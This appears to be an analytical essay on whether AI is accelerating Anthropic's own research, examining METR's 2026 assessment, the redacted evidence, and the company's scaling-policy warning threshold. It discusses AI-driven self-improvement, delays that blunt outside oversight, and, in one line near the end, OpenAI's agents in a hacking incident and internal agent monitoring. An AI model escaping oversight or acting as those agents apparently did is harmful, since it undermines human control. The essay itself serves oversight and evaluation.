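To estimate the actual gain, they use the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released alongside Claude Code in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave no uplift at the start and use the staff's fourfold figure for the end. Fourfold growth over 16 points works out to 9% per point. At that rate, the 4.5 points from a doubling of efficiency raise research effort by about half, which is less than the required doubling.

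Even 9% is probably an overestimate. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and note that total research output should rise by less than the uplift on people's own tasks. Using Kwa's figure of 2.5 instead of 4, the gain is about 6% per point.

But 9% is an average, and the most recent points may have added much more than the early ones. If uplift had reached only 1.5 after eight of the 16 points and then climbed to 4, the last eight would each have added about 13%, which is not far below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

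The evidence in the essay supports a feedback loop, but it doesn't show that the loop could keep accelerating by itself. "Compounding" is a fair word if it means only that each model helps to build the next. Favaro and Clark offer no measurement of whether that help grows faster than the work gets harder.

### Why the loop could weaken or strengthen

The gain per point could also fall. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest goes quickly at first and then slows, because a person still has to pick the remaining apples.

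Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit when AI improves only some of the algorithms that go into a model. Suppose two necessary processes each take half the compute, and Claude can improve only one. However much Claude improves that process, total compute can fall by no more than half, just as the researcher who codes instantly still has 20 hours of other work. Growth would speed up only temporarily unless AI also began to improve the other process. They expect the biggest gains where results are easy to check, which is also where Claude did best in Anthropic's tests.

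Revenue could strengthen the loop, because better models bring in more money for the chips and data used to improve the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening at individual AI companies. Their 15% threshold excludes this effect because it holds the supply of chips fixed. A company could therefore fall short of the threshold and still progress faster and faster for as long as investors and customers pay for more computing power.

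In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call its numbers very loose and a first draft. They list several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fade, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

The paper lists data that companies could collect to narrow this down. Anthropic could, for example, randomly give some teams more staff and others more compute, though that would be expensive. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. Their answers would give a rough check on Greenblatt's weights.

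## Independent assessment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving

Nobody had audited the figures in Anthropic's June essay, which, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, the company published days after filing to go public. Investors are likely to pay more for shares in a company whose product helps to build its own successor. That is a good reason to want the figures checked by someone Anthropic doesn't pay, though it is no reason to think they are false.

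METR published an independent assessment on 5 November 2026, two weeks before the shares began trading. It estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, and then tried to judge how much of the increase came from AI. The economic models work in the opposite direction, starting with how much faster people work and calculating the expected effect on AI progress.

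### METR's access to the company

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also shared its forecasts for a future model and its own analyses of how much AI sped up its work, according to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz.

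Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but that Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, so it had to take their scores from Anthropic's records and could not rerun a test to check whether the company had made a mistake.

Salvaggio writes that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and that METR has close ties to the industry. Anthropic did invite METR, but METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR does depend on AI companies for access and for free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. It needs these companies to invite it back, which gives it some reason to be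 polite. Still, METR had already published a critical review of Anthropic's February risk report, and it published another critical review on the same day as the assessment.

### How AECI turns test scores into a speed-up

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI introduced the original index in October 2025, as individual benchmarks saturated.

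An index of this kind estimates a difficulty for every benchmark and an ability for every model by finding the values that best reproduce all the scores. Suppose a 2024 model took an easy test, a 2026 model took a hard test, and a 2025 model took both. The 2025 model's scores then make it possible to compare the other two. Comparing those two directly on either test would be useless, because the 2024 model would get almost nothing right on the hard test and the 2026 model would get almost everything right on the easy one.

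Each model is a dot on a graph of ability against time. If ability rises by about the same number of points every year, the dots lie close to a straight line, and the slope of that line is the pace of progress. METR compared the slope from March 2024 to October 2025 with the slope since then. If Claude had gained 10 points a year in the first period and 19 points a year in the second, the speed-up would be 1.9.

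The date of each model matters as much as its score. An unreleased model has no launch date, but METR knew when most Anthropic employees had got access to it. Brinsa explains that this date puts it on the same timeline as the released models. Anyone who looks only at launches will miss models that are already helping to build the next generation.

### Results under different assumptions

In METR's main analysis, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Bot Mutiny also gives the other estimates. Each can be converted into the number of months the past year's progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

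| Analysis | Speed-up since October 2025 | Past year's progress at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9× | 23 months |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5× to 2.8× | 18 to 34 months |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× | 13 to 35 months |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× | 17 months |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index, which matter more. According to Brinsa, the range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed.

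That assumption affects the result because nobody can directly measure how much harder one test is than another. Suppose Claude used to gain 10 points a year and then took six months to get from one hard benchmark to the next. If those benchmarks are 10 points apart on the index, Claude is now gaining 20 points a year, double its earlier pace. If they are 6 points apart, its pace is only 1.2 times what it was. Most of the alternatives that METR tried fit the data about equally well, so better statistical analysis of the same scores would not show which one is right.

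The 1.4 for all developers is harder to dismiss. METR suggests two possible explanations for the gap between it and Anthropic's 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how quickly its models were improving, which would make the old slope too shallow and 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. If rivals' scores rose quickly in 2024 and 2025 partly because of such tuning, the old slope for the whole industry is too steep and 1.4 is too low. Anthropic may also have actually accelerated more than the others, in which case both numbers could be right.

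Anthropic's models improved relatively slowly for a stretch before late 2025, which could also exaggerate the change. But the baseline period was not slow by historical standards. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, a month after METR's baseline starts. If the industry then sped up by another factor of 1.4, it is now improving about 2.7 times as fast as it did before April 2024.

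A single big jump can also look like a steeper slope. A company that normally gains 10 points a year might train one unusually large model and gain 9 extra points from it. Its total for the year would be 19, the same as if it had improved at 1.9 times the old rate all year, but the next year it would gain only 10 again. Mowshowitz accepts that one could argue from the public models alone that there was a jump at Mythos Preview and the rate was otherwise unchanged. He thinks the unreleased models on METR's chart rule that out, because scores kept climbing after the jump. Those models do make a lasting change more likely, but a year of data on a few models is still not much evidence.

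Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and METR warned that the acceleration may not extend to other tasks. In METR's updated time-horizon tests, models did much worse on tasks where success depended on judgement.

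### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. By that guess, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the old pace.

METR, which had Anthropic's internal figures for training compute, confidently ruled out faster growth in compute as the explanation for the steeper slope. Models trained with more compute are usually better, but Anthropic's training runs were already growing during the baseline period, and that growth contributed to the old slope. Compute could therefore explain a steeper slope only if it had begun to grow faster.

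Other inputs are harder to exclude. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and that the company had roughly tripled in size within a year. Research can also go faster if a company gives its staff more chips for experiments, even if the final training runs don't get larger. Anthropic's employees had no consensus on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

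The index's acceleration in 2024 is another reason for caution, because coding agents did little of the work at AI companies then. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. A new training method can evidently almost double the index's rate of increase with very little help from AI.

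METR allows for something like this in its account of late 2025, when it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role. By October 2026 it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This change of cause is plausible, because a new method gives a burst of improvement that fades as researchers use up the easy gains. If the pace stays high a year later, something else must be sustaining it. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking this is AI, according to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

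The interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. In this example AI is helping human researchers. METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although staff described early signs that it might soon.

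Anthropic's models may have started improving twice as fast while people still made all the most important decisions about training. METR had warned of this possibility in its May review of the February risk report, objecting that Anthropic's argument didn't account for a large acceleration that might come before full automation.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment. In return, METR could say where Anthropic had removed material and whether a finding depended on it. METR writes that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that could help other AI companies move faster.

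This is a reasonable motive. A chart showing which training method had worked, and how well, would be very valuable to a competitor and would help it speed up, which is what people worried about the pace of AI least want. But a company about to sell shares also has commercial reasons to keep the chart secret, and an outsider can't tell which reason was behind a particular redaction.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

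Readers can see how steep the AECI line is and can argue about the assumptions behind it, but they cannot check how METR divided the credit between AI and everything else. They also cannot check METR's finding that no shortage of computing power or data was holding progress back, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check this either, though it may be the assessment's most important statement about the future.

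The redacted evidence is probably less decisive than its redaction suggests. METR says that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained uncertain how to interpret it. An unredacted version would let other experts dispute those interpretations, but they might well reach a similar range of estimates.

### Anthropic's own estimates after June

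In April, Anthropic had said that AI was well short of doubling its progress. Its next major statement was its 14 August risk report, which covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company now said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

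Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D as low. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's risk report, Anthropic did so with noticeably less conviction than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. Once models pass every test of whether they could speed up research, the company has to estimate the size of the speed-up, which is much harder.

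METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite. Brinsa describes a central estimate of a speed-up just under 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the figures in that version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

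The public sentence was therefore consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but readers couldn't tell from it how close that guess was to 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right because no available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR concluded, as quoted by Chan and Huamani, that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In his review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz had praised the company for revealing so much, on the assumption that it was not silently omitting the worst.

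This episode also complicates the idea that Anthropic exaggerates to impress investors, because in August it published a weaker claim about its speed than the one in its own files. Anthropic has reason to overstate its pace to attract investors, but also to understate it, since a pace above a safety threshold attracts regulators and creates obligations under its own policy.

Two later estimates appeared in system cards. Mowshowitz recalls that the card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and that the card for a smaller model in the Haiku line gave about 1.7. Newer unreleased models then brought the estimate to METR's 1.9. The Opus figure is a lower bound, so it doesn't contradict the 1.97 in the private report. But the company's published numbers don't rise steadily, and they may not all measure the same thing. A steeper line on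 AECI reflects every cause of faster progress, while a statement about AI's effect on research covers only one of them.

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it had been well short of seven months earlier.

### Whether the company crossed its warning threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous abilities in its models, defines that threshold. According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D. It must also be plausible that the increase comes from AI automating the work rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

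Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already met both conditions. A doubling satisfies the first, and METR's judgement that AI is the main cause satisfies the second.

Her reading is natural, but it depends on the baseline and on how much of the doubling AI has to cause. METR measured the speed-up against the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, including Anthropic's slow stretch, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's best sustained pace before AI helped much was 20% above the average for that period, METR's factor of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. METR's central judgement meets the test if a doubling mostly due to AI counts, but falls just short if AI has to double the pace by itself, because 80% of a doubling is a factor of 1.8.

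The policy's wording helps Cotra's case in one respect, since it is enough for Anthropic to expect a doubling. Anthropic has told investors that it may imminently reach the threshold, which is close to expecting to reach it.

In a separate review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers the earlier date, 15 July. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had then was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. The warning will no longer be early if Anthropic waits until the evidence is beyond doubt before treating the threshold as met.

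The delay matters more when progress is fast. The public learned of METR's view on 5 November, almost four months after the date it concerned. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in more than seven months. Brinsa similarly argues that, for all disclosures of this kind, outside oversight would have to act between an advance inside the company and its publication.

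### What a doubling implies about researchers' speed

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. She works backwards through the same steps as the economic models. For the pace of progress to double, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally to that improvement, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. With Greenblatt's weights, a doubling requires a labour speedup of 5.3 times, which is within her range.

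Cotra then raises the figure, because a company that finds improvements faster also uses up the easy ones faster. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute roughly made up for the increasing difficulty. The human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold progress at double speed. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary uplift would be around ten times, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

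Anthropic's staff reported something close to this in informal Slack polls in October, when their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In March the staff had reported a fourfold gain, while Kwa's central estimate for the same period was 2.5 and Redwood Research guessed 1.55 for Mythos Preview. If staff still overestimate in the same proportion, the October figure would be 7.5 using Kwa's estimate or about 4.7 using Redwood Research's. Both are within Cotra's range of four to nine and below her final figure of ten.

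The earlier formulas can also convert the poll result into a predicted pace of progress. With Greenblatt's weights, a true twelvefold uplift would make progress almost three times as fast. Under Anthropic's April calculation, which required a 40-fold gain to double the pace, progress would be about 1.6 times as fast. METR's estimate lies between them. These numbers are all imprecise, but doubling the pace no longer requires an implausible amount of help from AI, as it did under most estimates from the spring.

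The part of Cotra's post that drew the most attention was her statement that, if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The AECI data are little help in determining whether it is compounding, because a year at a higher but steady pace would look the same on METR's chart as the start of a runaway process.

### How observers read the result

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, found METR's conclusions alarming but unsurprising. People inside the AI companies had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and he thought outsiders should have believed them. He was more surprised that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated 1.15 or 1.2, even with engineers working 1.6 times as fast.

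Those low forecasts make the assessment somewhat more credible, because evaluators who had expected to find little were less likely to see a doubling in ambiguous data. However, Mowshowitz's argument that insiders deserved to be believed is weaker than he suggests, because most of them hold a stake in the company. He seems to recognise that trust has limits, since he supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence.

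Salvaggio doubts that the measurements are good evidence about self-improvement. He points out that benchmarks tend to use problems whose answers a computer can check. AI companies now train models directly on such problems, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. When a model reaches a correct answer, training makes it more likely to produce that kind of text again. This raises scores in code and mathematics, and Salvaggio accepts that the gains are real. But he argues that they don't show the models are also improving at the other things self-improvement would require.

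As evidence, Salvaggio cites an experiment that used questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a major AI conference. Agents had to design and run their own studies of these questions without seeing the papers, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents coped with the engineering but failed badly at the rest, ignoring feedback and continuing with approaches that were obviously not working. He also worries that many copies of one model will tend towards the same ideas, and Anthropic's agents did this in April when nobody gave them different starting points.

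His objection is strong against anyone who treats METR's result as proof that Claude will soon run the whole process, but weaker against the result itself. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and says that AI does not yet make major autonomous contributions to the core of training. Also, models that get better at checkable work can speed up a company even if its researchers still choose every question.

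### OpenAI's account of its own acceleration

Mowshowitz considers METR's finding consistent with what both OpenAI and Anthropic have said about their own research. But the evidence for OpenAI is the company's own account, much as Anthropic's figures were in June. The work on OpenAI that METR lists covers other matters, such as how OpenAI's agents behaved in a hacking incident and how well the company monitors the agents it uses internally. The 1.4 for all developers is a combined trend, so OpenAI's own models could be improving faster or more slowly than that. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that he supported independent evaluators with employee-like access, according to Chan and Huamani. With that access, METR or another group could make the same before-and-after comparison at OpenAI, which might help explain the gap between 1.4 and 1.9.
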